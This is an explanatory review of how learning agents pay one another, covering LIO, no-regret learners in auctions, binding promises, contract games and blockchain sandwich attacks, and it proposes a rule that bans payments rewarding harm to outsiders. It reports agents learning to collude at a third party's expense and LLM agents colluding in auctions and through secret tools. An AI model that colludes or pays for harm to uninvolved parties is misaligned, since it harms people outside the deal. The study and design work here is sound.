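# Banning side payments that reward harm to third parties among learning agents

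## How learning agents pay one another, and how a payment comes to reward harm

A side payment is a transfer of reward or money from one agent to another outside the rules of the game they are playing. Economists have long studied such transfers among people and firms. More recently, machine-learning researchers have built software agents that make them. Each agent learns by trial and error how to act, and can also give reward to another agent to change what that agent learns. These payments can bring about cooperation in games where selfish learners would otherwise leave everyone worse off. But an agent can also pay another to take an action that harms a third party. A ban on side payments that reward harm would forbid payments for such actions while leaving agents free to pay each other to cooperate. Hardly any research addresses such a ban under that name, so the relevant evidence comes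 from work on incentives between learning agents, contracts, collusion and the causal definition of harm.

The payer is the agent that pays, and the recipient is the agent it pays. An outsider is anyone else the deal affects.

### Rewards and social dilemmas

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns from a numerical signal called the reward. At each step it observes its situation, picks an action and receives a reward. Its policy gives the probability that it will pick each available action in any situation. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase its total reward over time. In the classical setting, the reward function belongs to the environment and agents cannot alter it, as Chelărescu (2021) explains in the review *Deception in Social Learning*. One agent can influence another only indirectly, by acting in the environment they share.

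That arrangement works badly in a social dilemma, a game in which each player does best by being selfish but all of them do badly if everyone is. A standard test case is Cleanup, a simple video game that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind described in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Five players collect apples from a field, at one point per apple. The apples depend on a distant body of water, which slowly fills with waste. As the waste rises, the apples grow back more slowly, and past a certain level they stop growing. Every episode (one full game) starts with the waste just past that level, so somebody has to leave the field and clean. Cleaning earns no points, and the apples that grow as a result go to the players who are in the field while the cleaner is away.

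Hughes and colleagues also defined games of this kind for any number of players. All players must do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and better than a cooperator does when everyone else defects. Defecting must also be tempting, either because few others cooperate and a cooperator would be exploited (which they call fear) or because many others cooperate and a defector can benefit from their cooperation (greed). When they trained ordinary learning agents on Cleanup, each on its own score, the agents failed to reach a good outcome for the group.

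The smallest social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with two players and two choices. Most of the work below uses a version in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does, so two selfish learners end up losing 2 each when they could have lost 1.

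### Learning to Incentivize Others

An obvious remedy in Cleanup is to let the apple pickers pay the cleaner, but this tends to fail if paying is just another action, "give reward", that each agent can choose. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains why. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it in the same episode, but a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has updated its policy, usually over many episodes. Within the episode, the payer gives up reward and gets nothing back.

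Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO) splits each agent into an ordinary policy and an incentive function, a learned rule that sets the agent's payments to the others. A separate procedure trains the incentive function. The agents play the game twice in each round of training.

Agents pay one another during the first play. The payer's incentive function is a small neural network that takes in what the payer observes and the actions all the other agents have just chosen, and outputs a payment for each of them. The network's final layer keeps every payment between zero and a cap, which the team set at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in their other games. Because payments cannot be negative, a LIO agent can reward other agents but cannot fine them.

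The recipient then learns from what happened. Its reward at each step is whatever the environment gave it plus whatever the other agents paid it, and it updates its policy in the usual way:

θ′ = θ + β · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | oₜ) · Gₜ

Here θ stands for the parameters of the recipient's policy, β for the size of the learning step, and π(aₜ | oₜ) for the probability the policy gave to the action taken at time t, given the observation. Gₜ is the total of all rewards from time t onward, with later ones discounted. It includes payments, so a point from another agent counts the same as a point from an apple. Actions followed by high totals become more likely.

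Next, the agents play again with their updated policies, and the payer's incentive function gets its own update. The algorithm works out how the payer's environmental return in this second play, J, would have differed had the payments in the first play been slightly different. With η for the parameters of the incentive function, the chain rule gives

∂J/∂η = Σ over recipients of (∂θ′/∂η) · (∂J/∂θ′)

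The first factor measures how a change in the payments would have changed the recipient's learning step. The algorithm can compute it because Gₜ includes the payments. The second factor measures how a change in the recipient's policy changes the payer's return. Their product gives the direction in which to adjust the payments so that the recipient learns to do more of what raises the payer's return.

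The payer also incurs a penalty proportional to the total it pays out. Too heavy a penalty drove all payments to zero before either side had learned what effect payments could have, while no penalty risked payments that served no purpose. Weights of a thousandth or a ten-thousandth worked well in experiments. The penalty applies only to the incentive function, so the payer's policy learns as if payments cost nothing.

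In the basic version, the payer has direct access to the recipients' parameters, which is a strong assumption for independent agents. Yang and colleagues also built a decentralized version, in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their observed behaviour and differentiates through an imagined update. It solved the games they tested, but more slowly than the basic version.

### What LIO achieved

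In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two LIO agents that follow exact gradients provably converge to mutual cooperation. In simulation, agents with approximate gradients came close to the same result. Yang and colleagues also paired one LIO agent with an ordinary learner that could receive payments but not make them. The LIO agent defected and paid its partner to cooperate, and together they lost about 3 per round, compared with 2 under mutual cooperation. So even in this first paper, an agent with sole control of the payments used them to raise its own return and lowered the joint total.

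The second test was Escape Room, a game the team designed. An agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only while a given number of other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses a point. Ordinary learners either stayed where they were or went straight to the closed door. LIO agents split the work, with some pulling the lever for pay while another left. Their joint score came near the best possible with two players and with three. In a lopsided version, only one agent could pay and only the other could pull the lever. The recipient's average reward ended slightly below zero, less than it would have had by standing still. The payer needed to make up for the recipient's lost point only early in training. Once the recipient had formed the habit of pulling the lever and was exploring less, smaller payments were enough to maintain the habit.

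Cleanup was the hardest of the three. The team used two small maps with two agents, simplified the controls, and compared LIO with several other methods over five runs. One LIO agent cleaned almost all the time, while the other picked nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their joint score approached that of a pair trained centrally to maximize the sum of both rewards.

To test what the apple picker's incentive function had learned to pay for, the team also exposed it to scripted partners. One partner cleaned successfully, one fired the cleaning beam and missed, and one wandered in the river. At several checkpoints up to episode 35,000, the function paid clearly more for real cleaning than for a miss. After about 40,000 episodes, it was paying for misses too. Yang and colleagues suggest that the real partner had by then settled into cleaning properly, so training no longer provided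 examples of the difference between cleaning and missing.

LIO is no longer a leading method. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, report that it cooperates well in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the original payoffs but less well when they are rescaled, even though rescaling leaves the dilemma unchanged. The size of the payments it learns is tied to the size of the rewards it trained on. They propose a method in which neighbouring agents exchange differences in reward instead. The basic form of LIO's incentive function is still in use, however. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), in which one leader pays a group of independent learners, also treats a side payment as a non-negative function of the recipient's situation and action.

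### The question the LIO paper left open

LIO's recipients cannot refuse a payment. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that a more intelligent agent might accept some incentives and reject others. In their broader impact statement, they add that because the agents still maximize their own individual rewards, it remains an open question how to stop an agent from "misusing the incentive function to exploit others". They point to research on reward tampering, which concerns agents that interfere with the source of their own rewards, as a possible source of answers, but do not pursue it.

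Chelărescu raised the same concern in a review a year later. Most work on agents that reward one another had assumed that they had similar policies and compatible aims. Chelărescu asked what happens when one agent competes with the others but can still shape what they learn. Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) gave a partial answer in *PIMbot*. In Escape Room, an adversarial agent sharply reduced the group's success by sending the others a large constant reward, because nothing in the design checks incoming payments.

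These warnings are mostly about harm to the recipient, which another agent's payments steer into acting against its own interests. Harm to an outsider is a separate problem that can arise without deception or an adversary, even when LIO works as its designers intended.

A payment can come to reward harm because the payer's training objective includes only its own return from the environment and the penalty for paying. The incentive function may well take the outsider's actions as inputs, since the payer observes what everyone does, but the objective does not include the outsider's reward.

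In the proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma, each update raises the payment for cooperation and lowers the payment for defection by an amount proportional to 2, the payer's gain when the recipient cooperates. The payer then loses 1 instead of 3, or nothing instead of 2. The updates promote cooperation because it profits the payer. If another action profited the payer more, the same update would promote that action, whatever it did to anyone else.

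None of the LIO experiments could have shown this, because none had an agent who was left out of the payments. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Cleanup runs had only two agents, and in the larger Escape Rooms every agent could both pay and receive payment.

### An example with an outsider

A game with three parties and one decision illustrates the problem. Agent A can pay agent B, while C, an outsider, can neither pay B nor veto the deal. B makes the decision. It can do nothing, clean the river so that apples grow for A and C, or block C's way to the field so that A gets all the apples. The numbers in this example are invented.

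| B's action | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff | Total | Payment B needs | A's payoff after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | none | 2 |
| Clean | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 | just over 1 | just under 3 |
| Block | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | just over 1 | just under 4 |

Without payments, B idles, because idling gives it 2 and either of the other actions gives it 1. A payment of slightly more than 1 is enough to get B to clean or block instead. A is left with about 3 if it pays for cleaning and about 4 if it pays for blocking, so it pays for blocking.

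B ends slightly better off than it started, A's payoff doubles, and C's falls from 2 to 0. The payment only moves reward from A to B, so the total stays at 6. If A had paid for cleaning instead, the total would have risen to 9 and all three would have gained.

Here, the baseline for measuring an outsider's loss is play without payments, in which C gets 2. A's payment to B for blocking is a harm-conditioned payment because it rewards an action that leaves an outsider below the baseline. A payment for cleaning would not be one, since cleaning raises C's payoff to 4. Both offers cost A the same and go to B through the same channel. They differ in the action that triggers the payment and that action's effect on C, so a rule against the harmful offer would have to identify that difference.

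When A pays B to harm C, B takes the money willingly and the loss falls on C, who was never asked. This differs from a threat, in which A promises to make B worse off unless B complies.

Suppose that in this game B starts by choosing each action a third of the time, A has one adjustable payment for each action, the learning steps are small, and the slight penalty for paying is ignored. A's average payoff is then 11/3. LIO's first update changes each payment in proportion to the gap between A's payoff from that action and this average. The gap is −5/3 for idling, +1/3 for cleaning and +4/3 for blocking, so the payment for blocking starts to grow four times as fast as the payment for cleaning. C's payoffs do not enter the calculation, so the result would be the same if C's payoff of 0 were −100. These figures are calculated from the update rule, not measured in an experiment, and a full training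 run with noise and exploration could go differently.

### Recipients that learn in other ways

The example does not depend on B learning as LIO's recipients do. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, study a much broader class, the no-regret learners. Regret compares what an agent actually earned with what it would have earned by playing the single best fixed action in every round, with everyone else's play left as it was:

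Regret = (total payoff of the best fixed action in hindsight) − (total payoff actually received)

For a no-regret learner, this gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average gap per round shrinks to zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well on average as it would have by sticking to any single action. Many standard learning algorithms have this property, so a result about no-regret learners applies to all of them, however each one works internally.

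In their model, whose main application is auctions, the human users first fix how much each agent will pay the others for each outcome. The agents then play many rounds under those terms. Unlike in LIO, payments come out of the payer's own payoff in full.

Suppose A now offers B 1 plus a small bonus ε for every round in which B blocks. Blocking then gives B 2 + ε per round, while idling still gives it 2. If B idled in a fixed share of the rounds, say a tenth, always blocking would have earned it at least ε/10 more per round on average. A no-regret learner's average shortfall must shrink to zero, so the share of rounds in which B does anything other than block must also shrink to zero. A smaller bonus may slow the learning, but B still ends up blocking in almost every round.

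Kolumbus and colleagues use the same reasoning to opposite effect in their opening example, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two no-regret learners defect and earn 1/3 each. One user has her agent pay the other agent slightly more than 1/3 whenever it cooperates. The other agent learns to cooperate while the payer keeps defecting, so the payer earns a little under 5/3 and the recipient a little over 1/3. Both agents gain, and the game has no third player who could be harmed.

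When A bears the full cost of its payments and only B has a choice to make, A's best purchase is the action with the highest combined payoff for A and B, because A has to make up whatever B gives up by not idling. In the example, that sum is 4 for idling, 5 for cleaning and 6 for blocking. If A and B were the only parties, the sum would be the total payoff, and A's selfish purchase would also be the best one for the group. With C present, the sum leaves out C's payoff, so A's purchase helps C only by coincidence. For example, if blocking were worth 3.9 to A instead of 5, A would pay for cleaning and C would end up with 4.

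## When payments between learners help everyone and when outsiders lose

Kolumbus and colleagues prove that when two no-regret learners are alone in a game, payments between them leave neither worse off, provided their users have settled on payments that neither user wants to change. The proof does not work for three or more agents.

### Payment policies

In their model, users fix the payments before play begins. User i's payment policy gives an amount pᵢⱼ(s) that her agent will pay agent j in any round where the agents' joint actions are s. Amounts run from zero up to a large cap, M. In a round that ends in s, agent i receives

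vᵢ = uᵢ(s) + Σ over other agents j of [pⱼᵢ(s) − pᵢⱼ(s)]

Here uᵢ(s) is agent i's payoff from the game itself, and the sum is what the other agents pay it minus what it pays them. The agent learns from vᵢ, and its user cares about the long-run average.

Only the agents learn, while the users choose their policies once, with full information. The analysis looks for an equilibrium, meaning a set of policies where no user would gain by changing only her own. Kolumbus and colleagues leave open how users would find one. LIO, by contrast, keeps updating its incentive functions during play. The theorems therefore describe where payments could settle, but offer little evidence on whether a learned incentive function would reach such an equilibrium.

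### Two players

Suppose a user would earn h if nobody paid anything, and earns less than h in some equilibrium with payments. She could change her policy so that, for every outcome, her agent returns exactly what the other agent pays it. The payments would then cancel, so both agents would face the original game again and she would earn h. She would be better off, so the original policies cannot have been an equilibrium. The same argument applies to the other user, so in every equilibrium both earn at least what they would have earned without payments.

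With three agents, this option may not exist. If A pays B, C cannot return that money. C can return only what A and B pay C, which may be nothing. C could try to outbid A for B's cooperation, but at its own expense. Kolumbus and colleagues note that some players may be unable to profit from counteracting payments that others make among themselves.

### What a payer has to cover

Another of their results gives the price of steering the other agents. Suppose the learners reach outcome x without payments, and user i would prefer outcome y. For y to last, every other agent must want to play its part, so i has to pay each of them whatever it could gain by switching to its best alternative. She can hold her own agent to its part by pledging large payments to the others if it strays. In the long run these pledges almost never come due. After some rearranging, paying is worthwhile when

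uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x) > Σ over other agents j of [uⱼ*(y) − uⱼ(y)]

where uⱼ*(y) is the most agent j could get while everyone else plays y. The left side is the payer's gain, and the right side adds up the other agents' temptations to leave y.

The right side of the condition does not compare payoffs at y with payoffs at x, so an outsider with no better move once the others play y adds nothing to the bill, however far its payoff has fallen. When A pays for blocking in the river example, A gains 3 and pays about 1, and C's loss of 2 does not enter the condition. Kolumbus and colleagues write the condition in terms of total welfare, which includes the outsider's payoff, but the outsider's loss reduces both sides by the same amount and cancels out.

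An outsider with a useful countermove has some protection, because the payer must either pay the outsider not to use it or accept an outcome in which the outsider does.

### Why users start paying

Many games are not stable as Kolumbus and colleagues define it, meaning that no user gains by starting to pay when the others pay nothing, whichever no-regret algorithms the agents use.

In one large group of games, learners can settle on an outcome with a lower total payoff than the best pure Nash equilibrium. A pure Nash equilibrium is a set of definite actions from which no player gains by departing alone, so agents who reach it don't need to be paid to stay. A user can steer the agents there with promises of payment that cost almost nothing in the long run. Because the total is higher at the equilibrium, at least one user must be better off there, and she has a reason to make those promises.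 The theorem guarantees that her payoff and the total will rise, but not that every other player's payoff will.

Users may also have reason to pay when learning can lead to only one outcome. In some two-player games, a player would earn more if it could commit to an action and let the other respond. A user can make this commitment by pledging to pay heavily whenever her agent takes any other action. Kolumbus and colleagues show that at least one user gains by paying if learning in a two-player game leads to a single fixed outcome and the players' best commitments lead to outcomes with different payoffs.

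So if a platform lets agents pay each other, its designer has little reason to expect that they won't. Whether these payments do harm depends on who else they affect, and auctions give the clearest cases of an outsider losing.

### Second-price auctions

The guarantee for two players covers only the players, who in an auction are the bidders. The seller makes no moves once the rules are set and takes no part in payments between bidders, and is therefore an outsider.

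In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If everyone bids what the item is worth to them, the seller collects the second-highest value. With two bidders who value the item at 1 and 0.5, the price is 0.5.

Now suppose the user with the highest value, v₁, chooses the following policy. When her agent bids exactly v₁, it offers each rival an equal share of a tiny amount ε, paid only if that rival bids zero. When her agent bids anything else, it pays its rivals a total of M, the maximum.

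The pledge of M makes v₁ the agent's best bid whatever the others do. It also prevents a rival from bribing the agent to bid low, since the bribe would have to make up for almost all of M. The rivals therefore face a constant bid of v₁, and to win they would have to pay more than the item is worth to them. Among losing bids, only a bid of zero earns a share of ε. Rivals that are no-regret learners therefore end up bidding zero in almost every round, and the winner pays zero, the second-highest bid.

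Kolumbus and colleagues prove this for any number of bidders, as long as the top two values differ. They also show that the rivals do best by paying nothing themselves, so the arrangement is an equilibrium to within ε. The seller earns money only in the early rounds, while the agents are still learning.

Earlier research found that no-regret bidders in second-price auctions tend to pay less than the truthful price even without side payments. The side payments remove whatever revenue is left, but they may not account for the whole fall from 0.5 to zero.

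The item still goes to the bidder who values it most, so the combined payoff of the bidders and the seller stays at 1. A designer who checked only total welfare would miss the seller's loss. A payment for bidding zero is harm-conditioned because it rewards an action that leaves the seller with less than they would get in play without payments.

### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. Kolumbus and colleagues study this auction with mean-based learners, a common type of no-regret learner that mostly picks whichever action would have done best so far. Suppose two such learners value the item at 1 and 0.5 and make no side payments. If their bids converge, the higher-value bidder wins at a price of about 0.5. The winner and the seller then each gain about 0.5, and the other bidder gets nothing.

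Suppose agent 1, the higher-value bidder, pays agent 2 an amount η whenever agent 2 bids zero. Agent 2 then has no reason to bid above 0.5 − η, since winning at a higher price would earn it less than η. Agent 1 therefore has no reason to bid above that level either.

Agent 2 does not bid zero every time. If it did, agent 1 would learn to bid almost nothing, and agent 2 could then win the item for a tiny bid and make close to 0.5. So both agents end up varying their bids. Agent 1's average payoff works out to

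0.5 + η(0.5 − η)

which is highest at η = 0.25. At that payment, no bid exceeds 0.25. Agent 1 bids zero half of the time, and agent 2 bids zero three quarters of the time. When agent 2 does bid some amount b, it wins with probability 0.25/(0.5 − b) and keeps 0.5 − b if it wins, so it makes 0.25 on average, the same as it gets for bidding zero. Agent 1 makes 0.75 on average from the auction and pays out 0.25 in three quarters of the rounds, which leaves it with 0.5625.

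| Values 1 and 0.5 | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, truthful bids, no payments | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second-price, ε for a zero bid | just under 1 | just over 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First-price, no payments | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First-price, 0.25 for a zero bid | 0.5625 | 0.25 | about 0.098 | about 0.910 |

Since no bid exceeds 0.25, revenue falls by more than half. The seller's figure of 0.098 follows from the two bid distributions if the agents bid independently, which they do in the Nash equilibrium but learners may not do exactly. On that calculation, the seller loses about 0.40 and the bidders gain about 0.31. The remaining 0.09 is wasted because agent 2, who values the item less, wins about 18% of the auctions. Kolumbus and colleagues calculate that this waste peaks at 8.96% of the full welfare, when the lower value is about 51% of the higher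 one.

These figures assume that only user 1 pays, but in an equilibrium of the two-bidder game, user 2 might pay too. User 1 can always return whatever she receives and make this offer, so she earns at least 0.5625 in every equilibrium. The seller therefore gets less than 0.4375, which is still a guaranteed loss, but a much smaller one.

Kolumbus and colleagues also simulated 100,000 auctions with agents that used Hedge, a standard algorithm that shifts probability toward actions with better past payoffs. When the agents' values were 1 and 0.5, their bids closely followed the predicted distributions. The share of auctions each agent won also matched the predictions across a range of values. Other algorithms gave similar results, with little variation between runs. Earlier theory had shown that collusive low bidding was consistent with no-regret learning in first-price auctions, but payments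 between agents are the first natural process anyone has described that leads to it.

The model is simple, with one item per round, fixed values and no budgets, and nobody has checked it against bidding on a real advertising platform. Competition from bidders outside the deal also limits the seller's loss. For three or more bidders, Kolumbus and colleagues analyse an offer in which the top bidder pays only the runner-up, for bidding no higher than the third-highest value. If a third bidder values the item at 0.4, the best such payment is 0.05 and the winning bid stays between 0.4 and 0.45. The third bidder therefore keeps the seller's revenue at 0.4 or above, even though it wins nothing.

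### Binding promises between rational players

Economists had asked a similar question about players who reason instead of learning. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) study players who, before a game, make binding public promises to pay one another specified amounts if particular actions occur. Ronald Coase had argued in 1960 that when bargaining is costless, people affected by one another's actions should be able to agree on an efficient outcome, here meaning one with the highest total payoff. Jackson and Wilkie show that these promises often fail to produce an efficient outcome, even with full information and perfect enforcement.

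For two players, the result depends on what Jackson and Wilkie call the solo payoff, which is roughly the most a player could secure if she were the only one who could promise payments. Their working paper illustrates it with a public good that each player can contribute to. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4. A player who alone could promise payments would offer the other slightly more than 1 to contribute and contribute nothing herself. She would end up with just under 3, so the solo payoff is 3.

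In an equilibrium where both players make definite promises and then take definite actions, each must get at least her solo payoff. Otherwise she could cancel the other's promises by matching them and add her own solo offer. In the public-good game, the two solo payoffs total 6, but the players' combined payoff is never more than 4. The players therefore choose their promises at random, and the efficient outcome cannot be sustained. It becomes sustainable if the payoffs are raised to 3 each when both contribute and 1 each when neither does, with 4 and 0 when only one does. In another example, the game had an efficient equilibrium without promises, and allowing promises eliminated it.

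These examples limit the guarantee for two learners, which relies on the same cancelling move. A user can match her rival's policy only if she knows it, so she cannot match one picked at random. Kolumbus and colleagues avoid part of the problem by capping payments, so that one user can pledge the maximum if her own agent strays and her rival cannot pay enough to undo the pledge. They note that without the cap, the second-price auction would have no equilibrium, because each bidder would keep trying to commit to the highest bid and pay the others to bid zero.

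### Promises among three or more players

Jackson and Wilkie find that promises can sustain many more outcomes when there are three or more players. Promises can then sustain every Nash equilibrium of the original game, as well as any outcome, with its original payoffs, that gives every player at least as much as some Nash equilibrium.

Commitments are harder to undo when there are more than two players. Suppose a player pledges to pay a large sum, L, to each of the others if she takes a certain action. If she has one opponent, that opponent can cancel the pledge by promising to pay L back. If she has two, an opponent acting alone would have to promise to pay back 2L but would receive only L. If the opponents could act together, they could undo the pledge, and Jackson and Wilkie expect the results would then be more like those for two players.

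Payments that help the players can still harm people outside the game. In Jackson and Wilkie's pricing example, two firms sell the same product and the cheaper one gets all the customers. Competition normally drives their profits to zero. But suppose each firm promises to pay its rival half the monopoly profit if it undercuts while the rival charges the monopoly price. A firm could gain at most that much by undercutting, so neither has a reason to do it. Both charge the monopoly price, and customers pay more than they would under competition.

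If the two firms choose quantities instead of prices, the same kind of promise fails. With a simple demand curve and no costs, monopoly profit is a²/4, where a is the price at which demand falls to zero. Each firm's solo payoff is at least a²/5. Together, these payoffs exceed the monopoly profit, so no split can satisfy both firms. Jackson and Wilkie's measure of efficiency leaves out consumers, and they remark that this failure is good for society.

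Adding a third firm reverses the result. With three identical firms choosing quantities, promises can sustain the monopoly output because each firm's commitment is now too expensive for another to cancel. Two firms can also sustain it with the help of a third party that sells nothing, if that party holds deposits they forfeit by breaking the deal. A rule that covered only payments between the firms would therefore miss a deal made through an escrow agent.

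Jackson and Wilkie also point to an older case in which the outsider is a business. In 1987, Aghion and Bolton showed that an established seller and its customer may sign a contract that keeps a new competitor out of the market, even when this is inefficient. In their model, the competitor cannot bid for the customer before the contract takes effect.

### Contracts in the Gifting game

In an early experiment with learning agents, an outsider lost everything, although the agents did not pay one another. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) built a game called Gifting in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must either give one of its own chips to another player or throw one away. When nobody has any chips of their own colour left, the players with the most chips share a prize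 of 1 equally, and the rest get nothing.

If everyone throws chips away, the game ends in a three-way draw worth 1/3 each. Two players who swap chips beat the third and get 1/2 each, but whoever gives first risks getting nothing back. Three independent learners failed to form an alliance on their own. They soon stopped giving and settled on 1/3 each. When the team replaced one learner with a program that copied another learner's moves, the copied learner learned to give, and the pair shared the prize.

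Hughes and colleagues then let some agents sign contracts. At each step, an agent could name a partner, the action it wanted from that partner and the action it promised in return. If two agents proposed the same contract, the environment held them to it by blocking every other action. When two learners could sign contracts and a third could not, the two consistently got 1/2 each and the third got 0.

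When all three could sign contracts, they competed for partners, and their rewards during training became erratic. In another version, an agent could break a contract but lost a point if it had not kept its promise within six steps. Learning to use these contracts from scratch is difficult, because agents that still act at random tend to break them and so learn never to sign any. The team therefore forced the agents to propose contracts some of the time during training. The agents first signed contracts to throw chips away, then discovered the benefit of contracts to swap them, and two-player alliances formed again.

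A ban on side payments would not apply to these contracts, because they bind the signatories' actions without passing any reward between them, and nobody receives the penalty for breaking a contract. The contracts do show that learners with a way to make binding promises can find and keep a deal that deprives an outsider of its whole payoff.

The prize was always 1, however many chips changed hands, so the allies' combined gain of 1/3 equalled the third player's loss. Hughes and colleagues still treated the result as a success. They compared the flow of chips to economic output and suggested, while warning that this was a toy model, that contracts had stimulated the economy.

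### Trading bots on blockchains

Payments at an outsider's expense already occur in cryptocurrency markets. A blockchain records trades in batches called blocks. Trades usually wait in a public pool, where anyone can see them, before they enter a block. The participant who proposes the next block can decide the order of its trades, which affects prices. The profit available from ordering, adding or leaving out trades is called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

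According to ESMA's *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a review by the European Union's securities regulator, specialized traders called searchers use bots to scan the pool of pending trades for opportunities. They send the proposer a set of trades in a particular order, with a bid for including it. On Ethereum, the largest blockchain for such trading, most of these sets and bids pass through intermediaries who assemble the blocks. The bid is a side payment in the sense used here because it depends on what the recipient does, and the trader whose order is being exploited is not a party to it.

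The best-known harmful use is the sandwich attack. Suppose an automated exchange holds 1,000 units each of coins X and Y, charges no fee, and sets prices so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. A trader who sends in 100 X would receive 90.9 Y. A bot that sees this order pays to go first and swaps 50 X for 47.6 Y, which raises the price of Y. The trader now receives only 82.8 Y. The bot then sells its Y back for 59.7 X, a profit of 9.7 X. These numbers are invented, but the sequence matches ESMA's description.

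The searcher pays the proposer, and the trader is the outsider. A searcher can also bundle its trades so that they either all go through in the right order or have no effect, which removes the risk that the attack fails halfway.

Who profits from harming the outsider depends on how many agents bid to do it. ESMA reports that competition often leads searchers to pay most of their MEV revenue to proposers, in some cases 90% or more. At 90%, the bot in the example would keep about 1 X and pay the proposer almost 9. In the second-price auction, by contrast, a single payer bought its rivals' cooperation for almost nothing.

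Some MEV does no obvious harm. Searchers also pay for the chance to buy a coin where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which brings the two prices together. *Review of Maximal Extractable Value & Blockchain Oracles* (Humphry, Avramovic and colleagues, 2024), a research note for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, found mixed views on which strategies were acceptable. The industry experts interviewed saw sandwich attacks as potentially unethical but valued the trades that align prices. The study was small and does not state the regulator's position. It recommends a classification that separates malicious MEV from benign, and a ban on harm-conditioned payments would need the same distinction.

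Payments that harm outsiders can be hard to tell from those that don't. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) describes this problem for maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit made by controlling which transactions enter a blockchain block and in what order. A high bid for a place in the block may come from someone planning to exploit another trader or from someone in a hurry. In a sandwich attack, the trades placed before and after the victim's may come from different anonymous accounts. Data on MEV are sparse, and ESMA concludes that the countermeasures tried so far have not solved the problem. But it finds that MEV profits come out of users' wealth.

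MEV is evidence that software pays for harmful actions in a live market. It is weaker evidence that agents learn to do this, because ESMA describes searchers who use sophisticated algorithms to find opportunities, not agents that learned by trial and error that paying for a place in the queue was worthwhile.

### Language-model agents

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether language-model agents will pay one another at an outsider's expense. The closest ones study collusion by other means. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), model-driven sellers traded with model-driven buyers, who were the outsiders to any collusion among the sellers. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other.

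*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) gave competing agents a secret tool that worked only if two of them activated it. One model's refusals blocked most of the alliances that other models sought. A side payment could weaken that safeguard by giving a reluctant partner a reason to agree, but testing this would require an experiment that includes payments.

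## The case for forbidding only payments that reward harm

When A pays B to block the field, or a bidder pays its rivals to bid zero, the payer offers more for one action than for another, and the better-paid action leaves an outsider worse off. A rule can forbid payments of this kind and allow others.

### The rule

Suppose the recipient is in a situation s and can choose among several actions. Let p(s, a) be what the payer's incentive function pays if the recipient takes action a. Let Q(s, a) be the outsider's expected long-run payoff after that action, assuming everyone then behaves as they normally would:

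Q(s, a) = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ · cₜ

Here cₜ is the outsider's reward t steps later, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let a₀ be a reference action. The rule bars the payment for a if

p(s, a) > p(s, a₀) and Q(s, a) < Q(s, a₀)

In the river game, idling is the natural reference action because B idles when nobody pays it, although other baselines are possible. Compared with idling, cleaning helps C and blocking harms C. A may therefore pay B more to clean than to idle, but not more to block than to idle.

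The rule applies to how payments vary with the recipient's action, regardless of how large the payments are. If A gave B one point whatever B did, the rule would allow it, because the payment gives B no reason to prefer one action to another. The rule would also allow the large constant rewards that Nikkhoo and colleagues' adversarial agent used to disrupt Escape Room. That attack needs a different remedy, such as a check on incoming payments.

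If the rule compares each action only with a₀, A could still pay B one point for anything except cleaning, and so outbid someone else who wanted the river clean. A designer could prevent this by comparing every pair of actions, so that no action earns more than an action that is better for the outsider. But then A couldn't pay B to carry its apples, which makes no difference to C, without paying at least as much for cleaning. Comparing only with a₀ is more permissive and allows ordinary trade like this.

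The rule requires less proof than the usual definitions of collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) describes a standard definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, which combines a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at someone else's expense. The payment rule doesn't require a designer to show secrecy or intention. The same paper objects that agents need not remain colluders or victims throughout a game. A rule about individual payments avoids this difficulty, because C can be the outsider to one payment and make the next. If a payment affects several outsiders, the designer should test its effect on each one separately, because one outsider's gain could otherwise hide another's loss.

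### Why long-run payoff matters

Suppose A pays B to dump waste into the river upstream. C keeps picking one apple per step for ten steps, until the waste arrives and the apples stop for good. C's next reward is the same whether or not B dumps the waste, so a rule based only on the next reward would allow the payment. With a discount factor of 0.99, C's long-run payoff is 100 if the river stays clean and about 9.6 if B dumps the waste.

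A rule based on the next reward can also forbid payments that help third parties. If A pays B to close the field for a few steps so that the apples can recover, the rule would forbid the payment because C loses a little now, even though C may gain much more later.

Discounting can also make delayed harm hard to detect. With a discount factor of 0.9, C's payoffs in the waste example are 10 and about 6.5. If the waste took a hundred steps to arrive instead of ten, the payoffs would be nearly identical, and a small estimation error could hide the harm.

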